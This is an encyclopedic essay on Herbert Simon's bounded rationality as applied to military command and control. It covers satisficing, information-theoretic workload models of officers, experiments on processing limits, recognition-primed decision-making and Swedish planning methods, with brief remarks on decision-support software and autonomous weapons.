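# Bounded rationality in military command, and what changes when decisions are delegated to AI

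## Command, control and Simon's idea of bounded rationality

Command and control (C2) means directing and coordinating military forces towards a goal, and also the people, procedures and equipment used to do so. Bounded rationality is a theory of choice developed from the 1940s onwards by the American political scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001). It holds that people mean to choose well but have limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate. The theory suits command because commanders choose with late and partial information, usually under time pressure, and because armed forces have long coped by dividing decision-making among many people. They now also give some of this work to software, including artificial intelligence (AI) that sorts reports, proposes targets and drafts plans. How much of a decision can safely be delegated to such software depends in part on which human limits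 it relieves, and Simon's theory gives a way to describe those limits.

### Commanders, staffs and the three levels of war

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996) defines command and control (C2) as the means by which a commander recognises what needs to be done and sees that it happens. C2 rests on the authority over subordinates that rank and law give the commander, who is also responsible for the results. The Marine Corps defines control as feedback, the information about an order's effects that lets the commander correct the next one.

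A staff is the group of officers who do the commander's preparatory and follow-up work. They collect reports, estimate what the enemy may do, work out candidate plans (courses of action), write the orders and monitor how the operation goes. The commander sets the purpose, picks among the plans, accepts the risk and answers for the outcome. In practice the division is less strict. In the short story that opens the Marine Corps manual, an exhausted general declines to read the new order that others have written for his whole force. His chief of staff, who knows what he intends, initials it and sends it out entirely on the general's authority.

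Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a single fight, such as which road a company takes or whether to fire on a vehicle. The time to decide ranges from seconds to about a day, and a mistake mainly harms the people nearby. At the operational level, commanders link battles into a campaign by deciding such things as where to hold the reserve and which river crossing to take first. They usually have days or weeks, and a bad choice can waste the gains from several victories. Strategic decisions settle what a war is for and what a country will spend on it. These can take months, and an error may be impossible to repair.

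The timings are only rough. A government warned of a missile attack has minutes to make a strategic decision, while a strike on one building can take far longer to plan. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes deliberate targeting as a process that may occupy hundreds of people for months. Tactical actions can also have strategic consequences, since one bomb on the wrong building can change the politics of a war.

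### What full rationality would demand

Simon set out the core of his argument in 1955 in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, which challenged the idea of "economic man", the perfectly informed chooser of economic theory. He wrote the first draft as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He then developed it under a contract with the Office of Naval Research and completed it with the help of a Ford Foundation grant.

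The classical theory starts from a set of possible actions, a set of outcomes, a value V(s) for each outcome s, and a probability P(s) that s will follow from a given action. For each action, the chooser multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The best action is the one with the largest total.

The arithmetic is simple, but to do it the commander would have to know every available action and describe every outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. She would also need a probability for each outcome and a consistent ranking of them all, including those that trade casualties against time or ground. Simon wrote that there is no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, in real choices of any complexity. He gave the example of chess, where the rules are fixed and nothing is hidden. From a position in the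 middle of a game, the next sixteen moves (eight by each player) can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. A commander in war also faces hidden information and an opponent who does not keep to the rules.

Simon's alternative is to simplify the values by counting each outcome as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Psychologists call the dividing line an aspiration level. The chooser examines actions one after another and takes the first whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. Simon tried a search of this general kind on two chess positions, looking for a clearly won position instead of the best one, and it cut the number of lines of play he had to examine to fewer than 100.

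Satisficing means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. Simon used the word in his 1956 sequel, which shifted the focus from the decision-maker to the environment and argued that a creature with modest needs can meet them with simple rules if its surroundings are regular enough.

Satisficing also lets a commander set a separate standard for each goal without measuring them all on a common scale. A commander who cannot say how many hours of delay she would accept to avoid one casualty can still require a plan with expected losses below a set number and arrival before a set time.

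When no option meets the standard, in Simon's account, the chooser can lower the standard or look for options outside the set considered so far. He noticed people doing the latter when he gave students and friends a problem in which one choice promised either a very large profit or ruin. They were extremely reluctant to stay within the options on offer and tried to invent safer ones.

### A route search with numbers

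Suppose a supply column must leave in sixty minutes. A drone crew can survey one route every ten minutes, so there is time for six. The staff turn each survey into a score from 0 to 100, and experience suggests every score is equally likely. Other units want the same roads, so a route the commander refuses goes to another unit and she cannot return to it.

In an appendix to the 1955 paper, Simon solves the same problem for a person selling a house, who must accept or refuse each day's offers before seeing the next day's. The lowest price the seller should accept today equals what they can expect to get by refusing and choosing well afterwards. The seller can find this price by working backwards from the last day.

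The sixth survey is the commander's equivalent of the last day. She must take whatever route it shows, which scores 50 on average, so at the fifth survey she should accept any route that scores above 50. Half the time the fifth route does, and those routes average 75. Otherwise she refuses it and gets 50 on average from the sixth. Before the fifth survey she can therefore expect 62.5, which becomes her standard for the fourth. Repeating this step gives the third column of the table below. The last column gives her standards if each further survey takes 5 points off her score, say because daylight is coming.

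| Survey | Minutes left after it | Accept at or above, if delay is free | Accept at or above, if each further survey costs 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 78 | 65 |
| 2 | 40 | 74 | 63 |
| 3 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 63 | 55 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 45 |
| 6 | 0 | any route | any route |

Suppose the surveys return scores of 61, 72, 66 and 71. If delay carries no penalty, she rejects the first three and takes the fourth, after forty minutes. The second scored a point higher but is no longer available. If each survey's delay takes 5 points off the score, she stops at the second.

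Over many such mornings, a commander who lowers the standard as the deadline approaches gets an average score of about 80 and uses just over three of the six surveys. A commander who insisted on 78 until the deadline would end up with no route more than a fifth of the time.

Simon does not mention that the standard falls, but this follows from his equation. The fall depends on a deadline and on refused options disappearing. If the roads stayed open and delay did no harm, she should survey all six and take the best, which would average about 86. If the roads stayed open but each survey took 5 points off her result, the right standard would stay at about 68. If none of the six routes met it, she would go back to the best one.

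Simon points out that to calculate the standard, the seller needs almost complete knowledge of how future offers will be distributed, which people seldom have. A seller without it starts with a high price, watches what offers come in and adjusts the price by feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains that many economists nevertheless read bounded rationality as ordinary maximising with the cost of search included. Simon objected that people do not generally know those costs either. The table is therefore useful for judging a commander's stopping point, but it describes her actual thinking poorly.

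### Bounded, irrational and biased

The commander is still acting rationally, because taking 71 at the fourth survey serves her aim, given what she could find out in forty minutes. She would be irrational if she acted against her own aims given what she already knew, for instance by sending the column down a road she believed the enemy had mined when she had a clear one.

In a 1976 paper, Simon distinguished substantive from procedural rationality. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the person's goals under the existing conditions. It is procedurally rational when the way the person decided was a sensible use of limited time and thought. A decision can meet one standard and fail the other, since a well-run search may still end in a bad route and a coin toss may pick the best one.

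Bias is a separate concept, meaning error in a predictable direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the best-known examples, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. One is loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky estimated in 1992 that losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains; a 2024 meta-analysis found a mean of 1.97. Another example concerns small probabilities. In an imagined game of Russian roulette, people will pay more to reduce the number of bullets from one to none than from four to three, although both changes reduce the risk by the same amount.

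A commander who sticks to a failing plan because giving it up feels like a loss may be showing a bias, which training or a blunt deputy might correct. Correcting it would not give her more information. Bias and bounded rationality overlap, since a simplified picture of the world can be wrong in a consistent direction. But simplifying does not always reduce accuracy. On small samples, counting the factors for and against has predicted outcomes better than statistical models with carefully fitted weights.

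### Why organisations hand people their premises

One person can examine only a little, so the obvious remedy is to divide the work among several people. Simon had argued this before the 1955 paper, in his book *Administrative Behavior* (1947). Heukelom (2006), in *What Simon Says*, considers the central theme of Simon's research to be that people organise themselves to become more rational than any of them could be alone.

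According to a passage from the book reproduced in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), a useful description of an organisation lists the decisions each person makes and the influences on each decision. Those influences take the form of premises, the starting points from which someone reasons. Simonsen, in *Simon, Administrative Behavior*, distinguishes two kinds. Factual premises describe the organisation and its surroundings, while value premises contain its goals and its moral and legal constraints.

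A company commander ordered to take a bridge by dawn without shelling the village gets her value premises from her superiors. The intelligence officer supplies factual premises, such as the enemy's position and the depth of the river. Together, these leave her a problem small enough for one tired person to solve. But she reasons from whatever premises she is given, so if the river is deeper than the report says, careful thought about the crossing will not help her.

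By 1971 Simon thought attention was the scarce resource. "A wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", he wrote in an essay that Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, excerpts at length. His example was a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind when world events were busy. It bought faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the officials, or the foreign minister, could read any faster.

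Simon argued that a new computer or office saves attention only if it takes over more reading from other people than it creates for them (Conversable Economist, *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). The U.S. Marine Corps makes the same point with a story about an intelligence officer who brings pages of printouts to his first briefing. The colonel cuts him off during the rainfall figures because he wants to know whether the helicopters can fly and whether his tanks will bog down.

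The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who was on the same panel as Simon, warned that filtering can remove relevant information. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch wanted some redundancy, with several paths for the same information, so that no single bottleneck could do this. This seems right for command, because whoever condenses the reports also decides what the commander won't see.

### Decision support, automated steps and autonomous weapons

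Machines now supply decision premises too. In public debate, people tend to confuse three arrangements between person and machine, which are easiest to tell apart by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

A decision support system gathers information, sorts it or recommends an action. If it suggests a route for a column, the column does not move until the commander orders it to. When a single step is automated, the machine carries out that step without waiting for approval and passes the result directly to the next person or system. For example, software merges radar tracks, or a computer steers a missile after a person has chosen the target and fired. By 1996, the U.S. Marine Corps had accepted that some control, such as guiding a missile in flight, requires speed and precision that only a computer can provide.

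The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, which Schraagen quotes, defines them as weapons that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon may attack even if the operator does nothing after switching it on.

The definition does not mention AI, and it covers some older weapons that use none, such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, guns from the 1970s that defend ships against incoming missiles. A person activates them and sets limits, such as the speed and angle of approach that count as a threat. The guns then search, track and fire by themselves. A weapon with an override button can still meet the American definition, but NATO's general definition of autonomy refers to a system working "without outside intervention", so two allied officers can mean different things by the word.

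A machine with a human "in the loop" waits for someone's approval before each attack. If the human is "on the loop", as with a supervised Phalanx, the machine proceeds unless someone stops it. Neither term specifies how long the person has to decide or what she can see.

Schraagen borrows from Simon to argue that every weapon has only "bounded autonomy", because people set the parameters within which it works. That is true of the ship's gun, but people can set those parameters without picking the target.

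A similar gap exists in decision support, where no one disputes that a human is in charge. Simon's 1955 model distinguishes all the actions open to a chooser from the smaller set she considers. Suppose planning software examines 400 routes for the column, discards 397 and shows the commander three. She compares them carefully, rejects the one ranked first and signs the order for the second. She could have asked for the full list if she had the time and some reason to doubt the filter. She has full formal authority and will answer for the result, but the software eliminated 397 of the 399 rejected routes.

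## How much information one decision-maker can process

Simon described the limits on a decision-maker without putting a figure on them. *Modeling the Interacting Decision Maker with Bounded Rationality* (Boettcher and Levis, 1981), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) funded by the US Air Force, proposed a way to quantify them for a trained military commander, as a maximum amount of information a person can process per second. Given that maximum, one can calculate how fast reports can arrive before an officer has to switch to a cruder way of deciding, and how fast before she cannot keep up at all.

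### Two stages, with a choice of procedures at each

In this model, a person makes a decision in two stages, first working out what the situation is and then selecting a response. Boettcher and Levis took this division from James March and Simon, who had described decision-making as discovery followed by selection, and also drew on J. G. Wohl's account of tactical decisions in the air force, in which a stimulus leads to hypotheses, then options, then a response.

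At each stage the person has several procedures to choose from. An air defence officer might estimate an aircraft's course from two radar plots or from six. She might then pick a weapon by a short rule, or by comparing every weapon in range. Procedures differ in how much work they take and how good the result is. Boettcher and Levis assume no fixed link between the two, so a laborious procedure can give a worse result than a quick one. The officer's only real decision is which procedure to use, because the input determines everything after that.

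The model applies only to well-defined tasks that a trained person repeats on a series of independent inputs, without learning along the way or remembering the previous case. A radar operator who sorts contacts all night comes fairly close to this description, but a general deciding where to commit her reserve does not, because she may face that choice only once in her career and needs to remember what happened the day before.

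### Counting the work in bits

Boettcher and Levis measure the decision-maker's work with information theory, which engineers first developed for communication systems. Its basic quantity is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Entropy is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which of several possibilities is true. If an officer may see any of eight equally likely kinds of contact, she needs three questions to identify it, so the entropy is 3 bits. If one kind turns up 93 per cent of the time and the other seven 1 per cent each, the entropy falls to about 0.56 bits, because she can nearly always guess correctly. The formula is H(x) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the probability of each possible input x.

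The total work in a decision, G, is the sum of the entropies of everything the person has to register or set on the way from input to response. Suppose an officer sees a contact in one of four quarters of the sky, all equally likely. She registers the quarter (2 bits), notes whether it lies in the northern or the southern half (1 bit), and fires if it is northern (1 bit for the response). The total is 4 bits. A result known as the partition law of information divides any such total into four parts:

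G = Gt + Gb + Gc + Gn

| Part | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput, Gt | How much the response reveals about the input | 1 bit: the response shows which half of the sky the contact was in |
| Blockage, Gb | Information in the input that does not reach the response | 1 bit: which of the two quarters in that half it was |
| Coordination, Gc | How far the steps and the response depend on one another | 2 bits: the quarter fixes the half, and the half fixes the response |
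| Internal choice, Gn | The uncertainty that remains once the input is known, here about which procedure she will use | 0 bits: she always uses the same one |

Blockage, the discarding of incoming information, is usually not a fault, because an officer with three weapons to choose from has to ignore most of what the radar shows. Internal choice can also be useful. Levis (1983), in *Information Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, points out that the uncertainty it creates may be information a person adds to help make the decision, although engineers treat such uncertainty on a telephone line as noise.

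Boettcher and Levis work through an example with 486 equally likely inputs, which carry 8.9 bits of uncertainty. Two of the ways to handle them, D2 and D3, each use a fixed procedure at both stages. The last row of the table below assumes the person can process 12 bits per second.

| | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput (bits) | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Blockage (bits) | 7.7 | 8.6 |
| Coordination (bits) | 109.9 | 102.5 |
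| Internal choice (bits) | 0 | 0 |
| Total work, G (bits) | 118.8 | 111.4 |
| Probability of a wrong response | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Seconds needed per input at 12 bits per second | 9.9 | 9.3 |

Coordination makes up more than nine tenths of the work in both columns. The input contains 8.9 bits, and the officer does over 110 bits of work on it, nearly all of it carrying intermediate results from one step to the next. Measuring an officer's load by the volume of messages she receives therefore misses most of her work.

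The totals also depend on how an analyst writes the procedure down. If the officer in the small example also labelled every northern contact "hostile" before firing, her total would rise from 4 bits to 5, though her inputs and responses stayed the same. Two analysts watching her could list different steps and get different totals, and neither could see what she does in her head. The totals are useful for comparing procedures written out in the same style, but a poor basis for comparing one officer's mind with another's.

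### The processing limit and overload

Bounded rationality enters as a single inequality:

G/τ ≤ F

Here τ (tau) is the average time between inputs, so a small τ means a high tempo. F is the processing limit, the person's maximum rate in bits per second. Boettcher and Levis did not measure F. The 12 bits per second in the table is an assumption for the arithmetic, as were the 20 and 25 they used the following year in a paper on teams.

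If a contact arrives every ten seconds, the officer can use D2, which takes 9.9 seconds, and she gets a quarter of the responses wrong. If contacts arrive every 9.5 seconds, D2 takes too long, so she has to use D3 and gets 38 per cent wrong. At nine seconds, both take too long and she is overloaded.

D3 takes about 6 per cent less effort than D2 but produces 50 per cent more errors. At ten-second intervals the officer handles 360 contacts an hour and gets about 90 wrong. At nine and a half seconds she handles 379 and gets about 144 wrong. The tempo has risen by 5 per cent and her hourly errors by 60 per cent. She is still keeping up, so anyone who watched only the queue of waiting contacts would see no problem.

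Satisficing adds another threshold. If her superiors accept an error rate of up to 0.30, D2 meets the standard and D3 does not. Between 9.9 and 9.3 seconds, she can therefore do the task, but not accurately enough. Boettcher and Levis distinguish this from overload, and in their model it always occurs before overload or at the same time as the tempo rises. It is probably more dangerous for a commander, because an officer who falls behind is easier to notice than one who keeps up but makes too many errors.

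Because τ is an average, the inequality also does not account for bursts. Sixty contacts spread evenly over ten minutes give the same τ as sixty in the first two minutes and none in the next eight, but the second pattern would overwhelm an officer who could handle the first. Levis's 1983 version of the model has a buffer in which signals can wait. The buffer helps only when a late response is still useful, which it may not be against an incoming missile.

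### Why alternating between procedures costs extra

An officer who cannot afford the better procedure every time might hope to use it some of the time. Boettcher and Levis show that this costs more than the average of the two. Each procedure has its own internal variables, such as running values, comparisons and cut-offs, and she has to set them up afresh whenever she comes back to it from another. If she uses a procedure for a share p of her inputs, the extra work for each of its variables is

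−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The average information needed to set up a procedure is zero if the decision-maker always or never uses it, and peaks at 1 bit if she uses it half the time. It is symmetric around that peak, so a procedure she uses for nine inputs in ten takes as much information to set up, on average, as one she uses for one in ten. This is because she often uses the frequent procedure several times in a row, and its variables are then already in place.

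Boettcher and Levis do not report how many variables D2 and D3 contain. If each has ten of its own, alternating evenly between them would average 115.1 bits before counting the work of switching. Setting up the variables adds 20 bits and choosing the procedure adds 1, for a total of about 136 bits, or 11.3 seconds per input at 12 bits per second. Even using D2 for one input in ten and D3 for the rest would take about 122 bits, more than using D2 every time.

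A mixture's error rate is the average of the two procedures' error rates, weighted by how often each is used, so using each half the time would give an error rate of 0.315. A mixture is therefore worth using only when switching between procedures adds little enough processing to stay within the limit. Boettcher and Levis find that in some of those cases a mixture is the best the person can do, and that sometimes only a mixture will meet the standard. With ten variables in each procedure, the officer would do better to use just one.

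In *Analysis of Preprocessors and Decision Aids in Organizations*, Chyen and Levis (1985) applied the same reasoning to a person alternating between two different tasks. They found that, at the same overall rate of inputs, she can never do better than with one task alone. If her processing capacity is limited, she may do worse, because the effort of readjusting leaves too little capacity for some of the better procedures. They offered this to explain a drop in performance that Kelly and Greitzer had observed in earlier Navy experiments. It suggests that two half-time jobs overload an officer sooner than their separate workloads would imply.

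### Twenty-one people and a simulated radar screen

Nothing so far shows that a real person has a fixed processing limit. Louvet, Casey and Levis (1987) looked for one in *Experimental Investigation of the Bounded Rationality Constraint*. They reasoned that people with plenty of time can work slowly and still finish, so the limit should show only when time runs short. If it exists, performance should hold steady as the time per task shrinks, then drop sharply at a point that differs from person to person.

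The 21 subjects, mostly present or former MIT students, played a much simplified air defence game. Each trial had four or seven incoming threats, each shown as a fraction, its distance over its speed. The threat with the smallest fraction would arrive first. The screen showed two fractions at a time. The subject pressed a key for the smaller one, which stayed on the screen while a new fraction replaced the other. This took three comparisons for four threats and six for seven. A clock hand marked the deadline, and a trial counted as a success only if the subject picked the right threat in time.

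Subjects had between 0.75 and 3.5 seconds for each comparison, in quarter-second steps. After half an hour of practice, each subject went through all twelve time limits 24 times for each number of threats, for a total of 576 scored trials per person over about two and a half hours.

Most subjects succeeded at a nearly constant rate when they had plenty of time, but less often as time grew short. S-shaped curves explained 98 per cent of the variation in the results on average, against 75 per cent for straight lines. Louvet and colleagues drew two tangents to each subject's curve, one along its upper plateau and one along its steepest part, and defined the subject's threshold as the point where the tangents crossed.

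| Threshold, in seconds per comparison | Mean | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four threats | 2.19 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 4.46 |
| Seven threats | 2.23 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 3.68 |

The average thresholds for four and seven threats are almost the same, and no subject did significantly better with one number than with the other. The longer trials demand more careful budgeting of time, but the work in each comparison is the same, so a threshold that changed with the number of threats could hardly have reflected a limit on processing. The subjects also spread their sessions over several days. Louvet and colleagues argue that large swings from day to day would have blurred the curves, and they take the lack of blurring as indirect evidence that a person's limit is stable over time.

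The result was less sharp than the word "threshold" implies. Two tangents to an S-shaped curve always cross somewhere, so finding a crossing point for all 21 people proves little by itself. The plateau is better evidence, because performance would not have levelled off if it had simply worsened with every quarter-second lost. Two subjects were still improving at 3.5 seconds, the longest time tested, so their thresholds are extrapolations.

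Louvet and colleagues also conclude that thresholds follow a normal distribution across people. Their test statistic was 5.65, just below the 5.99 needed to reject normality, and a sample of 21 people is too small to say much about the shape of a distribution. The evidence that thresholds vary widely is stronger. An organiser who planned for the average person, at 2.2 seconds per comparison, would overload about half the staff. If the distribution is normal, protecting 95% of people from overload would require about 3.4 seconds per comparison.

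The experiment did not measure F in bits per second. Louvet and colleagues assumed that each comparison takes a given person a constant amount of work, so that a stable threshold in seconds implies a stable limit in bits. They left the conversion for later. This avoids the difficulty of counting bits, but it means the experiment supports the existence of a limit without estimating its size.

The experimenters also tried to keep their subjects from changing procedure by telling them to ignore how far each threat appeared to be from the centre of the screen. Greitzer and Hershman had found that an experienced air intercept controller tended to judge by distance and ignore speed, though he could use both when told to. The instruction made the threshold easier to isolate, but it also prevented the first response the model predicts under pressure, a switch to a simpler procedure. The controller's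 habit suggests that professionals do make this switch, perhaps before they are forced to.

The subjects were also comparing fractions for a small fee, with no enemy trying to deceive them, no reason to doubt the data and no one to answer to. Louvet and colleagues extend their findings only to similar well-structured tasks, where they think a short calibration test could show how much work to give each person. Identifying and ranking radar contacts may be such a task, but judging what an enemy division intends to do next week almost certainly is not.

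### Help from other people

Boettcher and Levis also allow the officer to receive two kinds of input from the rest of her organisation. The first is an assessment of the situation, which she combines with her own before choosing a response. They call its effect indirect control and connect it with Simon's point that organisations guide people by shaping the premises they reason from. The second, which they call direct control, is a command that restricts or replaces her choice of response procedure.

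An outside assessment adds to a commander's work because she has to combine it with what she already believes, but it can also save work if it spares her from switching between procedures. Suppose her own assessments point to situation A half the time and situation B the other half, and each situation has its own response procedure with fifteen variables. Switching between the procedures adds an average of 30 bits of processing per input, and the variation in her response adds 1 more. If she always concludes from a neighbouring unit's assessments that she is facing A, she uses one procedure every time and saves the 31 bits. If combining the two assessments takes 12 bits, she processes 19 fewer bits per input overall. With only four variables in each procedure, she would save 9 bits but still need 12 to combine the assessments, so she would process 3 more bits than before.

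Her workload falls by the same amount whether or not the neighbour is right, so a lighter workload doesn't show that the help is good. If B actually occurs half the time, she now gives the wrong response to half her inputs, with less effort than before. Boettcher and Levis make the general point that whenever the organisation could choose its assessments to improve her performance, it could also choose them to damage it.

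Depending on the protocol, a command can mildly restrict the decision-maker's choices or override them completely. Under a complete override she makes no choice in the second stage, though she still chooses how to assess the situation. Her workload may hardly fall, because she still has to interpret the order and carry out the procedure. If a superior orders a different procedure each time, she also bears the full workload of switching between them. As with assessments, the order may be better or worse than what she would have chosen.

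The most useful kind of help depends on which part of the decision takes the most effort. If a commander spends most of her effort assessing the situation, a partial assessment from outside can reduce her work considerably and let her cope with a higher tempo, while an order about how to respond changes little.

### Teams with and without a supervisor

The same trade-offs apply to whole teams. In *On the Design of Information-Processing and Decisionmaking Organizations*, Boettcher and Levis (1982) compared two ways for three people to run a group of anti-aircraft missile batteries. In one, each person covers a third of the sky and shares information with the neighbours about aircraft that cross a boundary. In the other, two people cover half the sky each, and a supervisor decides who takes the aircraft near the dividing line. They calculated that the supervised team can reach a lower error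 rate but can't cope with as high a tempo as the team of equals.

Jin and Levis (1990), in *Effects of Organizational Structure on Performance*, made a similar comparison with real teams of three in a simulated naval air battle. In their model, the supervised team's subordinates had the heaviest workload. They had to report any aircraft in the overlap between their sectors, wait for an order and then reconcile it with what they could see themselves. Jin and Levis predicted that as time ran short, the team structure with the highest minimum workload would fail first, and their results agreed. Differences in individual ability mattered less where members depended more on one another's decisions. In this task the least laborious procedure was also the most accurate, the reverse of D2 and D3, so people under pressure had no more laborious but more accurate method to abandon. Jin and Levis warn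 that their heavily simplified battle may not reflect real naval operations.

### Help from machines

A machine can also supply the outside assessment. Chyen and Levis examined a device they call a preprocessor, which does some of the assessing before the officer sees anything. They compared an officer who assesses the situation herself with one who receives the same assessment from a machine. The second officer and the machine together do more work than the first officer, but the second officer herself does less. A device that filters out irrelevant data can also help by leaving the officer more time for each remaining input.

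The calculation assumes that the aided officer passes the machine's assessment straight to the second stage without checking it, and the model's entire saving comes from skipping that check. If she also made her own assessment and compared the two, she would have her original workload plus the comparison, unless the machine's answer also made the response easier to choose. The same applies to an officer who reviews targets nominated by software, and she has to finish each check before the next nomination arrives.

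## How experienced commanders choose under time pressure

In Boettcher and Levis's worked example, an officer who runs short of time switches to a less demanding procedure and makes more mistakes. But their model leaves out learning, and years of experience may give a commander a procedure that is both quick and good. The American psychologist Gary Klein has spent much of his career studying people who seem to have such a procedure.

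### Recognising a situation and testing one action

In 1986 Klein and two colleagues published a study of the commanders of firefighting companies. They had expected that a commander under pressure would narrow the choice to two options and compare them. As Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recount, the commanders usually thought of only one option, and it was all they needed. Klein called this strategy recognition-primed decision. For a company commander whose leading vehicle comes under fire from a wood beside the road, it would go like this:

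1. She recognises the type of situation, an ambush from one side, because it resembles others she has met or trained for.
2. A workable action comes to mind: lay smoke and attack around the left of the wood.
3. She runs the action through in her mind and sees her vehicles stuck in the stream on the left.
4. She adjusts the plan by sending infantry across on foot. If she could not easily repair it, she would reject it and test the next most plausible action in the same way.

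A commander who takes the first action that works is satisficing. Simon's 1955 model doesn't explain why a good option would come up early in the search. Klein attributes this to experience, and research on chess supports him. Adriaan de Groot found that grandmasters generally saw the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. Simon and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Simon later wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition".

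The fireground commanders had more than ten years of real and imagined fires to draw on. But researchers in Klein's tradition mostly identify experts by their reputation among colleagues and their record of good outcomes, which is a looser test than comparing each decision with the best one available. The study shows that respected commanders seldom compare options, but a second option might sometimes have been better.

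In 1993, Klein's colleagues Kaempf, Wolf and Miller reported much the same on US Navy ships equipped with Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. They studied how captains and their tactical action officers, who direct a ship's weapons, reach decisions. When these officers were working out what was happening, 87 per cent of their exchanges of information involved matching events to something familiar, and another 12 per cent involved building a story to explain events that matched nothing they knew. When they chose a response, they recognised a suitable tactic from the rules of engagement 94 per cent of the time. *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) is among the studies that found that experienced decision-makers put more effort into understanding the situation than into weighing alternatives.

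These percentages depend on how the researchers classified what officers did and said. The 94 per cent is also weaker evidence of intuition than it seems, because the rules of engagement left officers little choice of response once they had decided what a radar contact was.

### Formal planning and Thunholm's alternative

Armies teach their staffs a quite different method. Peter Thunholm, a Swedish lieutenant colonel and psychologist, described his army's process in a conference paper, *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("A step towards a prescriptive model for military tactical decision-making", 2000). The process had 21 steps before anyone wrote an order. At its centre, a staff officer worked out at least two things the enemy might do and three courses of action for his own side, each in some detail and through to the end of the battle. He then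 scored the three courses of action against a list of factors and recommended one.

Thunholm saw three purposes in such a process: to serve as a checklist, to improve the decision, and to give officers a common method, so that any of them can join an unfamiliar staff and take part at once. The common method matters more as armies grow more specialised. A German division had about 40 kinds of military job in 1939 and about 900 in the mid-1980s. Even when a commander recognises a situation at once, the people in those jobs still need to be told what to do.

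Thunholm's main complaint was that the process took too long and misdirected officers' effort. They learned to accept the information they were given quickly and rather uncritically, then work at length on three detailed options, none of which could capture a battle in which each side keeps reacting to the other. Thunholm had experienced this himself. In the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021), he recalls that officers who used the methods they had learned never finished in time and began to doubt themselves.

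His alternative, Planning Under Time pressure (PUT), builds on a planning model by Klein and John Schmitt. The commander first decides what the mission must achieve and draws the desired end state on a map. She then assesses the situation, sketches one or more rough concepts and sets criteria for success. The staff develop a single concept into a full plan, play it through against the enemy's likely reactions and repair the weak points before she decides. PUT keeps the mental test from Klein's model but runs it on a map, where other people can use the written criteria to challenge the plan.

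*The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises two experiments that compared the model (PUT) with the Swedish Army's planning process. Participants decided significantly faster with PUT, and their plans were on average as good in the first experiment and better in the second. With PUT, participants also felt less time pressure and had more confidence in their decisions, and they rated it far better for realistic conditions (5.1 against 2.7). In a separate comparison, planning was about 20 per cent faster with Schmitt and Klein's model than with the army's process.

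The results are encouraging, but Thunholm was testing his own model, and his summary does not give the number of participants. If the experiment was small, finding no difference in quality is weak evidence that there is none. The higher confidence also does not show that the plans were better.

His most telling result may be that 90 per cent of participants chose a course of action before the prescribed moment. Anyone who has already chosen may use the remaining analysis to justify the choice. Software that drafts three courses of action in minutes could address the complaint about time, but it would not make a commander keep an open mind while reading them.

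By 2006, PUT was the only tactical planning model that Sweden's National Defence College taught its army and navy officers. According to Wallin's *Rethinking Military Planning*, its use has stayed mostly at the lower tactical levels. Shattuck and Lewis Miller note that the US Army also included parts of this research in its 2003 manual on command and control.

### Errors that survive training

Kahneman and Tversky started instead with the errors people make when they trust quick judgements. In their work, a heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard question with an easier one. These shortcuts usually work well enough, but they can also produce biases.

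Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just heard. If researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another group the same question with $30,000, the groups' own estimates of the price can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two numbers. People confidently deny that the first number influenced them. A staff's first guess at enemy strength could affect a commander's estimate in the same way.

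Confirmation bias means favouring evidence that fits what one already believes and explaining away the rest. Framing means choosing differently when the same outcome is described differently, such as preferring a withdrawal that "saves 400 of 600 soldiers" to one that "loses 200". Experts can make similar errors. In Tversky and Kahneman's first study, experienced methodologists, including two who had written statistics textbooks, chose poor sample sizes when they relied on intuition.

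Almost any decision can be made to fit a bias once the outcome is known, so the defeats that writers on military history often blame on these biases are weak evidence. Kahneman had better evidence from the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training in 1955. After watching them in field tests and interviewing them, he felt sure he could tell who would do well in training and in combat. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity.

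*Explaining the offensive bias in military tactical thinking* (2019) reports another measurement, a survey of Swedish officers in which 60 per cent of senior officers, and as many as 80 per cent of those in the army, showed a bias towards the offensive. A survey can establish that preference, but not whether attacking would have been the worse choice in a given case. Neither finding tests anchoring, confirmation bias or framing in a command decision. It is reasonable to infer from civilian experiments that these effects also occur in officers, but this is an inference, not a tested result.

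### When to trust intuition, and how much of war qualifies

Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed, and found that they mostly agreed. They conclude that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues to what is happening or will happen next, and a person who has had a proper chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

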